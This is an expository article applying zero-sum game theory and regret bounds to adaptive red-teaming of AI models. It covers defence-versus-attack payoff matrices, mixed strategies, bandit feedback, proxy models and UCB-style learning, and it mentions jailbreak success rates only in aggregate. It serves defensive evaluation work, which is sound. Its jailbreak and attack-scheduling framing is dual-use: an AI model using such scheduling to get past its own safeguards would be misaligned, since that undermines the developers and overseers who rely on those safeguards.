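# Saddle-point regret guarantees for adaptive red-teaming with unknown payoffs and imperfect proxy models

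## What does an evaluator's red-teaming problem look like as a game?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile outsider does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. Red teams often look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are common. Participants in one competition found more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production AI systems, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), although developers have also made their safeguards take much more work to break.

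Unlike a benchmark, which puts the same questions to every model, a red team adapts to the model it is testing. This makes it better at finding worst cases but makes its results harder to interpret. The results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use, and a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. So an evaluator with a long list of attacks, a few candidate defences and a limited budget has to decide what to try next and how much to trust the results.

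The evaluator can use game theory to handle both decisions, treating attacker and defender as players in a repeated game whose payoffs nobody knows at the start. Learning theorists have proved bounds on how much a player loses while learning the payoffs, compared with someone who already knew them. This loss is called regret, and it comes in several kinds. To use any of these bounds, the evaluator must first define the game exactly.

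### The payoff matrix

Red-teaming studies usually report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. A judge decides whether an attempt succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function that takes the model's response and the harmful request behind it and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a person, a simple text-matching rule or another language model.

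Language models usually produce their responses with some randomness, so the same attack can fail on one try and work on the next. A study's success rate therefore estimates an underlying probability, and which probability it estimates depends on how the study counts successes. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and another 0.31, but the two scores measured different things. The higher score in effect counted a success if any of 392 sampled responses got through, while the lower one rested on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

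A trial is one attempt with one attack against one defence. The payoff A_ij is the probability that defence i stops attack j in one trial. These probabilities form the payoff matrix A, with defences as rows and attacks as columns. The defender picks rows to maximise the payoff, while the attacker picks columns to minimise it. The attack success rate for a pair is one minus the payoff.

Here is a small example with invented numbers:

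| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Defence 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Defence 1 is excellent against attack 1 but poor against attack 2, while defence 2 is safer because it does reasonably well against both. Each column stands for a family of attacks, such as those that work in a single message or those that unfold over a conversation.

Tables with this crossed pattern occur in practice. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) compares defences for language-model agents, some written by hand and some produced by a method called HARD, which revises the software around the agent in response to its failures. Against one kind of adaptive attack, the variant HARD-Both had the lowest attack success rate of all the defences, 26.5%. Against another kind, the variant HARD-Policy did better than HARD-Both, with an attack success rate of 4.8% compared with 12.1%, so neither variant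 is the better choice against both kinds of attack.

### Why the defender should mix

Suppose the defender in the invented example must commit to one defence, and the attacker finds out which. Under defence 1 the attacker uses attack 2, and the defender stops 50% of attempts. Under defence 2 the attacker uses attack 1, and the defender stops 60%. So the best single defence is defence 2, which guarantees that the defender stops at least 60% of attempts.

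The defender can do better by randomising. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. In a deployment it could mean routing each incoming conversation at random to one of the two defences, with odds that attackers may know and a draw that they can't see. Let p be the probability of defence 1. The defender then stops attack 1 with probability

0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.3p,

and attack 2 with probability

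0.5p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.3p.

The first expression rises with p and the second falls. The attacker will pick whichever is lower, so the defender does best where the two are equal. Solving 0.6 + 0.3p = 0.8 − 0.3p gives p = 1/3, where both expressions equal 0.70. A defender who uses defence 1 a third of the time and defence 2 the rest of the time therefore stops 70% of attempts whatever the attacker does, while the best single defence guarantees only 60%.

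The same calculation works from the attacker's side. If the attacker uses attack 1 with probability q, defence 1 stops 0.5 + 0.4q of attempts and defence 2 stops 0.8 − 0.2q. Both equal 0.70 at q = 1/2, so an attacker who splits attempts evenly between the two attacks keeps the defender's success rate at 0.70 whatever the defender does.

That the two calculations meet at one number is no accident. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they always do in a finite game of this kind. Write x for the defender's mixed strategy, y for the attacker's, and xᵀAy for the resulting expected payoff. Then the minimax theorem states that

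max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = V.

The left side is the most the defender can guarantee, and the right side is the least the attacker can hold the defender to. Both equal V, the value of the game, which is 0.70 here. A pair of strategies that achieves this value is a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. In the example, the saddle point is (1/3, 2/3) for the defender and (1/2, 1/2) for the attacker.

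*Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) gives a shortcut for a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d). The game has a unique saddle point that requires mixing exactly when both entries on one diagonal exceed both entries on the other. Its value is then (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d). In the example, 0.9 and 0.8 both exceed 0.5 and 0.6, so the value is 0.42/0.6 = 0.70. If defence 1 stopped attack 2 with probability 0.85 instead of 0.5, this condition would not hold. Defence 1 would beat defence 2 against both attacks, the attacker would settle on attack 2, and the game would have a pure saddle point, a single cell with value 0.85. Games with a pure saddle point are generally easier to learn.

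Larger tables need a computer, but finding the saddle point of a known matrix is a linear program, which takes little computation. Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *Game of Phones*, did this for a related problem, automated agents that waste phone scammers' time. They gave each side ten tactics and simulated 300 conversations across three language models, for a total of 10,247 turns. For each model, they filled in every cell of a ten-by-ten table with the average outcome of the turns on which that pair of tactics occurred, then solved for the equilibrium. Each cell had roughly 34 turns on average, so the equilibrium they computed is for a game with estimated payoffs.

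Evaluators usually average scores over a test suite, which hides how differently these defences perform against an attacker who adapts. If an evaluator runs equal numbers of attacks 1 and 2, defence 1 scores (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70, defence 2 scores (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.70, and the mixture also scores 0.70. Against an adaptive attacker, they guarantee 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 respectively.

### Who moves first

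In the matrix game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. This may seem wrong for language models, which read the prompt before they answer, and several papers do model the game sequentially. In *MAGIC* (2026), a study of attackers and defenders trained against each other, the attacker selects a prompt and the defender then responds to it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also lets the defender's response depend on the prompt, and a reward model's score for the exchange counts for the defender and against the attacker.

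The conflict is mostly about vocabulary. A row of the payoff matrix stands for a whole defence, such as a trained model together with its filters and instructions, and the operator chooses it before the prompt arrives. The probability in each cell already accounts for how that defence responds to the prompt. If an operator could reliably recognise the attack family and switch defences in time, that switching rule would be a third row, with entries 0.9 and 0.8. The attacker would then choose attack 2, and the value would rise from 0.70 to 0.80. If instead the attacker could see which defence the operator had drawn for each conversation, the value would fall from 0.70 to 0.60.

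A system can also be unsafe at a saddle point. Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium their defender responds safely to every prompt, but the proof relies on the defender always being able to give a plain refusal, which their reward model scores as safe. An operator with a short list of imperfect defences has no such fallback, and in the example 30% of attempts still get through under perfect play.

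### What the evaluator gets to see

So far both players have known the table. A real evaluator starts without it and learns about it one trial at a time. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, set out the model that most later work follows. (Their column player is the one who maximises, so their formulas run the other way round.) In each round the row player picks i, the column player picks j, and both observe

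r = A_ij + noise,

where the noise averages to zero. Intrusion detection is among their examples: an attacker tries to get into a system, a defender tries to stop it, and neither knows at first how likely detection is for each pair of actions.

Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because the player learns only about the lever they pull. In red-teaming, the outcome r is normally 1 for a stopped attack and 0 for a successful one, and the noise is the difference between that outcome and the probability that the attack is stopped. This noise is large. If defence 2 has a 60% chance of stopping attack 1, a hundred trials will give an estimate between about 0.50 and 0.70 about 95% of the time. Those trials also give no information about the other three cells.

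Theorists call feedback informed if the learner sees the opponent's action as well as the outcome, and uninformed if the learner sees only the outcome. An operator who knows that an attack got through, but not which family it belonged to, has uninformed feedback. At the opposite extreme is full information, where the learner gets a noisy reading of the entire matrix in every round. To get that, an evaluator would have to run every attack against every defence in every round, which is what a clever method is meant to avoid.

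The number of trials required also explains why proxy models are appealing. Twenty defences and fifty attacks make a thousand cells, and a hundred trials in each makes 100,000 trials. A proxy is a stand-in that takes less effort to run than the real system, and the evaluator uses it to guess payoffs. It can be a smaller model, an older version, a simulator, or a predictor trained on the cells already measured. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses a predictor of this kind. Its payoffs come from a network simulator that has to run many times for each pair of attacker and defender policies. The method spends a fixed budget on the pairs that seem to matter most to the equilibrium and predicts the rest. Red teams also use proxies to develop attacks. They construct an attack on one model and then try it on another, which Chouldechova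 and colleagues call a transfer attack.

Proxies are biased as well as noisy, and repeating the measurement does not remove the bias. The standard measure of a proxy's worst-case error is τ, the largest difference between a proxy payoff and the corresponding true payoff. If an older version of the model gave the table [[0.85, 0.6], [0.6, 0.75]] for the running example, its errors would be 0.05, 0.10, 0 and 0.05, so τ would be 0.10.

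### Three positions an evaluator may be in

Different theorems apply depending on who chooses the rows and who chooses the columns.

In a test bed, the evaluator chooses both players' moves, which is the easiest position to be in. *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner who may sample any cell of the matrix and wants to identify a pure saddle point, where one exists, in as few samples as possible. A successful attack in a test bed harms nobody, so the evaluator can ignore how many succeed along the way and consider only the number of trials and the quality of the final answer.

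On a live system, the evaluator chooses the defence and outsiders choose the attacks. Every successful attack now does real damage, so losses during learning count. The evaluator also loses control over which cells it can measure, because, as Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) stress in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, an opponent can refuse to play certain columns. Suppose outsiders use only attack 2 for a year. The evaluator learns the second column well, finds that defence 2 stops 80% of attempts, and does better than the value of the game. If it has settled on defence 2 when attack 1 arrives, it stops only 60% of attempts and can't work out the right mixture, because it has no data on the first column. Attackers succeed less often while they hold back an attack, but they also keep the evaluator from learning about it.

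The theorems for the live position hold against a very capable opponent. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) lets the opponent choose each move knowing the true matrix, the whole history and the learner's current mixed strategy, but not the learner's random draw. A guarantee against this opponent also covers attackers who know less, as most real attackers do.

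In the third position the evaluator only attacks, as an outside red team usually does. If the defence stays the same throughout, the matrix has a single row and the problem is no longer a game but an ordinary multi-armed bandit, in which the evaluator divides a limited number of trials among options whose success rates are constant but unknown. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a red-teaming system built this way, with each attack strategy as an option and success as the reward. One of its selection rules, Upper Confidence Bound, adds a bonus to each attack's observed success rate, larger for attacks with fewer trials, and picks the attack with the highest total. In the tests on one target model, one attack type succeeded in 30 of 36 trials (83%) under one rule and in 4 of 7 (57%) under another. Small counts explain much of a gap like that. If the true rate were 83%, seven trials would produce four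 successes or fewer about one time in ten.

A bandit algorithm's results apply only to the defence, or row, it faced. Against defence 2 in the running example, attack 1 succeeds 40% of the time and attack 2 only 20%, so a good algorithm concentrates on attack 1. Against defence 1 the rates are 10% and 50%, so attack 2 is better. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) makes the same point about real defences, which change some attacks' success rates far more than others. An old ranking of attacks would stay useful if every defence cut all the rates by about the same factor. If the defender randomises with constant odds, the attacker still faces a bandit problem, though at the odds (1/3, 2/3) both attacks succeed 30% of the time and neither is better. Once the defender starts responding to the attacks, the problem is a game again, with the evaluator choosing the columns.

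### What the theory assumes

In all three positions, the basic theory makes the same four assumptions. The lists of defences and attacks are finite, and the players use nothing outside them. The matrix is fixed, so each A_ij stays the same in every trial. The noise has zero mean, so the recorded outcomes for a pair average out to its true payoff, which requires, among other things, a judge without systematic error. The two sides have exactly opposed interests, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

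## Which kind of regret matters to an evaluator?

Regret is the total payoff of some benchmark minus the total payoff of the learner. Theorists use several benchmarks, and the same play can have low regret against one and high regret against another. For the defender, regret is the expected number of extra attacks that got through compared with the benchmark.

### Four definitions

Suppose the game lasts T trials. In trial t the defender uses defence iₜ and the attacker uses attack jₜ. Writing A(i, j) for the entry A_ij, the defender's total expected payoff is

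P = Σₜ A(iₜ, jₜ).

External regret compares P with the single defence that would have done best against the attacks that actually came:

external regret = max over i of Σₜ A(i, jₜ) − P.

Nash regret compares P with the value of the game, V:

Nash regret = T·V − P.

Pure-strategy maximin regret has a lower benchmark. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, compare the learner with the best guarantee available to a player who knows the game but never randomises. If v = max over i of min over j of A(i, j), then

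pure-strategy maximin regret = T·v − P.

Joint saddle-point regret allows the payoff matrix to change from trial to trial. Let Aₜ be the matrix in trial t, and let P now add up the entries of these changing matrices. Then

joint saddle-point regret = |P − value of (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T)|.

If the payoff matrix A never changes, the sum of the matrices over T rounds is T·A and its value is T·V, so joint saddle-point regret is the absolute value of Nash regret. When the players randomise, all four definitions use expected payoffs.

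The joint quantity has two names, and the second is easily confused with the one-player Nash regret above. *The Online Saddle Point Problem and Online Convex Optimization with Knapsacks* (Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu, 2018) introduced it as "SP-Regret", short for saddle-point regret. A follow-up, *Competing Against Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games with Evolving Payoffs* (Rivera Cardoso, Abernethy and colleagues, 2020), renamed it Nash equilibrium regret. It differs from one-player Nash regret because it has an absolute value and assumes that one decision maker chooses for both players. That assumption makes sense for the problems these papers address. For example, a retailer with limited stock can treat pricing as a game against an imaginary opponent who sets a penalty for running the stock down, and compute both sides' moves.

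### Ten trials of the running example

The running example has rows (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8), with V = 0.70 and v = 0.60.

Suppose that in ten trials the attacker uses attack 2 eight times and attack 1 twice. A first defender uses defence 1 in three of the attack 2 trials and defence 2 in the remaining seven of the ten trials, for a total of 3 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 6.7. A second defender faces the same attacks, uses defence 2 every time, and gets 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 7.6. Using defence 1 every time would have given a total of 5.8.

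| | Benchmark | First defender (6.7) | Second defender (7.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| External regret | 7.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Nash regret | 7.0 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Pure-strategy maximin regret | 6.0 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Joint saddle-point regret | 7.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first defender does better than the best guarantee available without mixing defences, slightly worse than the value of the game, and much worse than defence 2 would have done. The second defender does better than the first, but its joint saddle-point regret is twice as large because the absolute value counts results better than the value of the game as errors. An operator who wants to stop attacks has no reason to mind such results.

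### Why the first three always come in the same order

In both columns of the table, pure-strategy maximin regret is the smallest of the first three and external regret is the largest. Ito and colleagues give a short proof that, for a fixed matrix, this is always so:

pure-strategy maximin regret ≤ Nash regret ≤ external regret.

All three subtract the same P, so we only need to compare their benchmarks. A single defence is a special case of a mixture, so the best guarantee from a single defence, v, can't exceed the best guarantee from a mixture, V. This gives the first inequality.

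The second follows from the defender's saddle-point mixture, which earns at least V in expectation against every attack and so would have earned at least T·V over the T attacks that actually came. The mixture's total is a weighted average of the single defences' totals, so the best single defence would have earned at least as much. The external benchmark is therefore at least T·V. In the ten trials, the mixture (1/3, 2/3) would have earned 5.8/3 + 2 × 7.6/3 = 7.0, which is less than the 7.6 from defence 2.

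An upper bound on external regret also bounds Nash regret and pure-strategy maximin regret, but if only pure-strategy maximin regret is bounded, the other two can still be much larger. Nash regret exceeds pure-strategy maximin regret by exactly T(V − v), which is 0.1 per trial in the running example. Over 1,000 trials, a defender with zero pure-strategy maximin regret has let through 100 more attacks than it would have at the value of the game. Theorists accept the lower benchmark because regret against it can grow much more slowly. If the game has a pure saddle point, the two benchmarks are the same, since v = V.

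### The case against external regret

Maiti and colleagues, in their paper on Nash regret, argue against using external regret, even though it is the strictest of the three. Their example is rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the value of the game is 0.

Suppose the opponent plays rock about a third of the time, paper about two thirds, and never scissors. The learner then earns about 1/3 per round from paper, which beats rock and ties with paper. Scissors also earns about 1/3, since it loses a third of the time and wins two thirds. If the opponent tilts its mixture by 1/(16√T) towards rock, paper becomes the better reply, and if it tilts by the same amount towards paper, scissors does. The tilt is too small for the learner to detect its direction reliably in T rounds. Whatever the learner does, its external regret is at least √T/128 for at least one direction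 of tilt.

The opponent loses a lot by playing this way. If the learner's external regret is at most T/10, a weak requirement, the learner still earns at least T/3 − T/10 = 7T/30 in total, although it would have earned nothing at the saddle point. Over 10,000 rounds, the opponent gives up at least 2,333 points in return for a guaranteed 0.78 points of external regret. A self-interested opponent would not do this. The external benchmark also changes with the opponent's choices, while V is fixed. Maiti and colleagues prefer Nash regret for both reasons.

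In the running example, however, the attacker gives up much less by using this trick. The two defences tie only when the attacker mixes evenly, which is already its saddle-point strategy. By making small deviations around that mixture, an attacker can force external regret of order √T while giving up at most order √T. The rock-paper-scissors construction relies on a tie between the learner's best replies away from the saddle point. Larger tables often have such ties, so the argument shows that external regret can mislead, but not that it always does.

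### The case for external regret

Nash regret doesn't penalise a defender for failing to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Suppose attackers use attack 2 in all of 1,000 trials. A defender who sticks to the saddle-point mixture stops 700 and has zero Nash regret. Defence 2 would have stopped 800, so the defender's external regret is 100. An operator whose users suffered those 100 attacks would want to know about them. Real attackers often copy a technique that worked for somebody else, so opponents who play badly are worth planning for.

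External regret is also easier to check afterwards. If the attacks are fixed messages, an evaluator can replay the logged messages against the other defences and estimate how many each would have stopped. Nash regret is harder to check because it depends on V, which the evaluator doesn't know until it has learned a good deal about the game.

The replay is flawed because it holds the attacks fixed. In the ten trials above, defence 2 scores 7.6 on the benchmark. An attacker who noticed that the defender always used defence 2 would have switched to attack 1, and the total would have been 6.0. External regret is therefore less informative the more quickly attackers react to the defence.

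### When the matrix changes

When the payoff matrix is fixed, an evaluator doesn't have to choose between joint saddle-point regret and individual regret, which is external regret computed for each player separately. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that regret per trial shrinks towards zero. If the defender's individual regret is sublinear, P can't fall far below T·V, and if the attacker's is also sublinear, P can't rise far above T·V. Joint saddle-point regret is then sublinear too.

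This no longer holds once the matrix can change arbitrarily. Rivera Cardoso and colleagues prove that no algorithm, even one that chooses for both players and sees each full matrix after the trial, can keep joint saddle-point regret and both individual regrets sublinear on every sequence of matrices. Their proof uses matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The following version uses probabilities as payoffs and 1,000 trials.

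For the first 500 trials, defence 1 stops attack 1 and nothing else, and defence 2 stops attack 2 and nothing else. Then one of two things happens:

| | Trials 1–500 | Trials 501–1,000 | Value of the summed matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | Matching pennies | Every pair has payoff 0.5 | 500 |
| Scenario 2 | Matching pennies | Defence 1 stops everything, defence 2 nothing | 500 |

Suppose an algorithm keeps all the regrets small. In scenario 1, small joint regret means the defender stops about 500 attacks in total. Small individual regret for the defender means no single defence would have stopped many more than 500. Since the second half contributes 250 whatever anyone does, neither defence can have matched many more than 250 attacks in the first half, so the attacker must have split the first 500 attacks about evenly.

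The algorithm can't tell the scenarios apart during the first half, so it plays that half the same way in scenario 2. In that scenario, using defence 1 throughout would have stopped about 250 attacks in the first half and all 500 in the second. The algorithm therefore has to stop about 750 attacks to keep the defender's individual regret small, but about 500 to keep joint regret small. It can't do both, and the gap of 250 grows in proportion to the number of trials. The contradiction depends only on the defender's individual regret, so dropping the requirement on the attacker's wouldn't help. Rivera Cardoso and colleagues note that the conflict can disappear under further assumptions, for example if each matrix is an independent draw from one distribution.

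Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, use the matrices of scenario 2 to argue that the joint benchmark is the wrong one. If both players use the saddle point of the current matrix in every trial, the defender stops 250 attacks under the first matrix and 500 under the second. We couldn't expect better play, yet the joint saddle-point regret is 250, a quarter of all trials. (On their payoff scale, from −1 to 1, it is half.) They say the joint notion can make sense only when one algorithm controls both players, and they propose comparing P with the sum, over all trials, of the value of each trial's matrix. In this example that sum is 750 and the regret is zero.

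Their replacement keeps the absolute value but applies it after summing over rounds, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. *Proximal Point Method for Online Saddle Point Problem* (Meng and Liu, 2024) gives a sequence of games in which payoffs are above the value in half the rounds and below it in the other half. The regret never exceeds 1, although the players never get close to a saddle point.

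### The cumulative saddle point

Vyas and Bullins (2026), in *Online Min-Max Optimization*, go back to the summed game but change what they measure. Let (x′, y′) be the saddle point of A₁ + … + A_T, which they call the cumulative saddle point, and let xₜ and yₜ be the mixtures that the players use in trial t. With the defender maximising, their measure, the static duality gap, is

Σₜ (x′ᵀAₜyₜ − xₜᵀAₜy′).

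The first term is the payoff the benchmark defence would have received against the actual attacks, and the second is the payoff the actual defence would have received against the benchmark attack.

This gap fixes both faults of the joint notion. If the players use the saddle point of every matrix Aₜ, with value Vₜ, then x′ᵀAₜyₜ is at most Vₜ and xₜᵀAₜy′ is at least Vₜ. Every term is then zero or negative, so the gap never penalises perfect play. The gap is also compatible with individual regret. Adding and subtracting xₜᵀAₜyₜ splits the sum into two parts, one no larger than the defender's individual regret and the other no larger than the attacker's. So any algorithm that keeps both individual regrets sublinear also keeps the gap from growing linearly.

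Vyas and Bullins also show that, under their algorithms, the players' average strategies converge to the cumulative saddle point, which a small regret of the kind Zhang and colleagues propose doesn't ensure. But their proof covers payoffs that curve in each player's strategy, and the payoff xᵀAy of a matrix game is linear in each. In the running example, each side's saddle-point mixture holds the payoff at 0.70 whatever the other side does. The two terms therefore cancel in every trial, and the static duality gap is zero however badly either side plays. For an evaluator with a payoff matrix like this one, the new benchmark avoids the old contradiction but doesn't measure how well either side plays.

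### Which regret for which evaluator

Joint saddle-point regret is a poor target for an evaluator, even in a test bed where the evaluator chooses both players' moves, as this measure assumes. Suppose the evaluator runs defence 1 in all ten trials and alternates the two attacks. The total is 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5 = 7.0, so the joint regret and the defender's Nash and external regrets are all zero, yet defence 1 guarantees only 0.50. The attacker's individual regret reveals this weakness, because playing attack 2 every time would have held the total to 5.0. The evaluator should therefore keep both players' individual regrets small. With a fixed matrix, their sum divided by T equals the duality gap of the players' average strategies. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) relies on this link, by which the average strategies of two learning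 players approach a saddle point at a rate set by their average regret.

Nash regret best suits the operator of a live system, because it measures losses against a level the operator could have guaranteed whatever the attackers did. If the logs show that attackers repeat themselves, external regret is also worth tracking, because it measures how much the operator loses by not exploiting the repetition. Pure-strategy maximin regret suits an operator who must eventually commit to one defence, perhaps because a customer or regulator approves a single configuration. That operator could never have guaranteed 0.70 in the running example, so 0.60 is the fair comparison.

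An outside red team that only attacks should care most about external regret, with the signs reversed so that it counts missed successes. The three one-player notions coincide if the defender has only one defence, but differ when it can choose among several. Suppose the defender could mix defences but uses defence 2 in all of 1,000 trials. A red team that splits its attempts evenly between its two attacks succeeds about 300 times and has zero Nash regret, while attack 1 alone would have succeeded about 400 times. The red team's job is to find that kind of weakness, and only external regret counts the 100 successes it missed.

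## How much does it cost to learn an unknown game against any attacker?

An operator who starts without the payoff matrix can't play the saddle-point mixture from the first trial, and so incurs some Nash regret while learning. O'Donoghue and colleagues proved an upper limit on this regret that holds against every attacker, including one who knows the true matrix and the defender's current mixture and always replies with the most damaging attack. The limit grows with the square root of the number of trials, so the average regret per trial shrinks towards zero. The rate depends on the constants and on the size of the matrix. Below, m is the number of defences, k the number of attacks and T the number of trials.

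### An optimistic algorithm

O'Donoghue and colleagues adapt the bandit rule Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) to games by giving every cell of the matrix its own bonus. The defender needs informed feedback, because the algorithm keeps a separate average for each pair of defence and attack. Each trial has three steps:

1. For every cell, take the average outcome so far, Ā_ij, and the number of trials behind it, n_ij. Compute the optimistic estimate Ã_ij = Ā_ij + √(2 log(2mkT²)/n_ij). For a cell with no trials, use an average of 0 and set n_ij to 1.
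2. Treat Ã as if it were the true matrix and solve for the defender's best mixture.
3. Draw a defence from that mixture, observe the attack and the outcome, and update the average for that one cell.

The bonus is large enough that Ã_ij almost never falls below the true payoff. For a 2×2 matrix and 10,000 trials, the natural logarithm is 20.5, so the bonus is 6.4/√n. It exceeds 1, the whole range of a probability, until the cell has 41 trials, and is still 0.13 after 2,500.

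Suppose attackers in the running example have mostly used attack 2. Each defence has 2,500 trials against attack 2 but only 100 against attack 1, and all four averages happen to equal the true payoffs. The optimistic matrix is then:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0.90 + 0.64 = 1.54 | 0.50 + 0.13 = 0.63 |
| Defence 2 | 0.60 + 0.64 = 1.24 | 0.80 + 0.13 = 0.93 |

On these numbers attack 2 is the only threat, so the algorithm uses defence 2 every time. If the attackers now switch to attack 1, the defender stops 60% of attempts instead of the 70% it could guarantee. But the attackers can exploit the algorithm's overestimate only by adding trials to the overrated cell, and those trials correct the estimate. After about 280 of them, the optimistic estimate for that cell drops below 0.93 and the algorithm starts to mix in defence 1. By then, about 28 more attacks have succeeded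 than would have at the guaranteed rate.

### Why the regret stays small

The proof generalizes this argument in four steps. Let xₜ and yₜ be the defender's and attacker's mixtures in trial t, and suppose for now that every optimistic estimate is at least the true payoff.

The first step uses optimism. Raising entries of a matrix can't lower its value, so V is at most value(Ã). The defender's expected loss in trial t, V − xₜᵀAyₜ, is therefore at most value(Ã) − xₜᵀAyₜ.

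The second move uses the attacker's best response. The defender chose xₜ as the best mixture for Ã, so on Ã it earns at least value(Ã) against any attacks at all, including yₜ. Replacing value(Ã) by xₜᵀÃyₜ can only increase the expression, and the loss is at most

xₜᵀ(Ã − A)yₜ,

which is the average amount by which Ã overrates the cell that the players land on. The value of the game has dropped out, and so has any assumption about how the attacker behaves.

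The third step adds up the bonuses. The overestimate in a cell is about as large as its bonus, which shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits so far. A cell with N visits therefore contributes a constant times 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, and this sum is at most 2√N.

The fourth step adds up the contributions of all mk cells. The visits to these cells sum to T, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the square roots of the visit counts sum to at most √(mkT). The worst case occurs when the visits are spread evenly over the matrix.

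There remains the chance that the estimates are wrong somewhere. Over the whole run its probability is at most 1/T, and an error can cost at most T, so it adds at most 1 to the expected regret. O'Donoghue and colleagues arrive at

Nash regret ≤ 1 + 2√(mkT log(2mkT²)).

The factor 2 is too small for the proof given. In the third move, summing √(2/n) over N visits gives about 2√2·√N, not 2√N. The proof also includes only the bonus in the overestimate and omits the error in the average itself, which can be just as large. Correcting both mistakes raises the factor from 2 to 4√2, or about 5.7. The regret bound still grows at the same rate, but it is about 2.8 times larger.

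An evaluator who records only whether an attack was stopped can also halve every bonus, which halves the bound. This is possible because the theorem allows noise with a standard deviation of up to 1, while a yes/no outcome has at most 0.5. With both changes, the factor is 2√2, or about 2.8.

### The bound in numbers

Dividing by T gives the largest average loss per trial that the theorem permits.

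| Matrix | Trials | Published bound | Corrected, for yes/no outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 2×2 | 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 20×20 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 20×20 | 1,000,000 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 20×20 | 26,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

For a 20×20 matrix and 10,000 trials, the bound is vacuous because it exceeds 1, the most a defender can lose per trial when payoffs are probabilities. The published bound first drops below 1 at about 45,000 trials and reaches 0.05 at about 26 million. Halving the bonus for yes/no outcomes reduces the 26 million to about 6 million, but also correcting the constant raises it to about 54 million. These trials are attacks on a live system, so a loss of 0.05 per trial over 26 million trials means 1.3 million more successful attacks than at the saddle point.

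The 0.18 bound for a 2×2 matrix is informative in general but close to useless in the running example. The worst cell there has a payoff of 0.50, so the defender can't lose more than 0.20 per trial. Always using defence 2 loses at most 0.10, and tossing a coin between the two defences loses at most 0.05. The published bound falls to 0.05 only after about 167,000 trials. However, the operator doesn't know in advance that a coin toss would do so well. The theorem also covers a matrix where one defence stops every attack and the other stops none, and there a coin toss would lose 0.5 per trial.

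The number of trials needed for a given loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells, so doubling the number of attacks roughly doubles the trials needed. This dependence comes from the algorithm, not the problem. Exp3, an older bandit algorithm, doesn't use the matrix. It keeps one score per defence and shifts weight towards defences that have done well. Its external regret, and therefore its Nash regret, is at most of order √(mT log m), which doesn't depend on the number of attacks, k. Ignoring constants, the bounds for 20 defences, 20 attacks and 10,000 trials are 0.08 per trial for Exp3 and 1.0 for UCB. Exp3 also doesn't require observing the attacks.

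No algorithm can beat √T regret across all matrices, because a game with a single attack is an ordinary bandit problem, where √T is the best possible. On a fixed matrix, regret can grow more slowly. Zhang has an algorithm whose regret grows only as log² T, though Maiti and colleagues show that UCB's regret still grows as √T on an easy 2×2 game.

### How Thompson sampling fails

Thompson sampling is the main alternative to UCB in ordinary bandit problems. The learner keeps a probability distribution over what the payoffs might be, draws one possibility from it in each trial, and acts as if the draw were true. For a matrix game, this means drawing a whole matrix and playing its best mixture. O'Donoghue and colleagues found a 2×2 game in which this loses a constant amount per trial forever. Here it is with their payoffs rescaled to probabilities:

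| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 1 or 0 | 0.5 |
| Defence 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The defender knows three of the entries and thinks the fourth is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 1, defence 1 is better against both attacks, and the value is 0.5. If it is 0, the best strategy is to play each defence with probability 0.5, and the value is 0.25.

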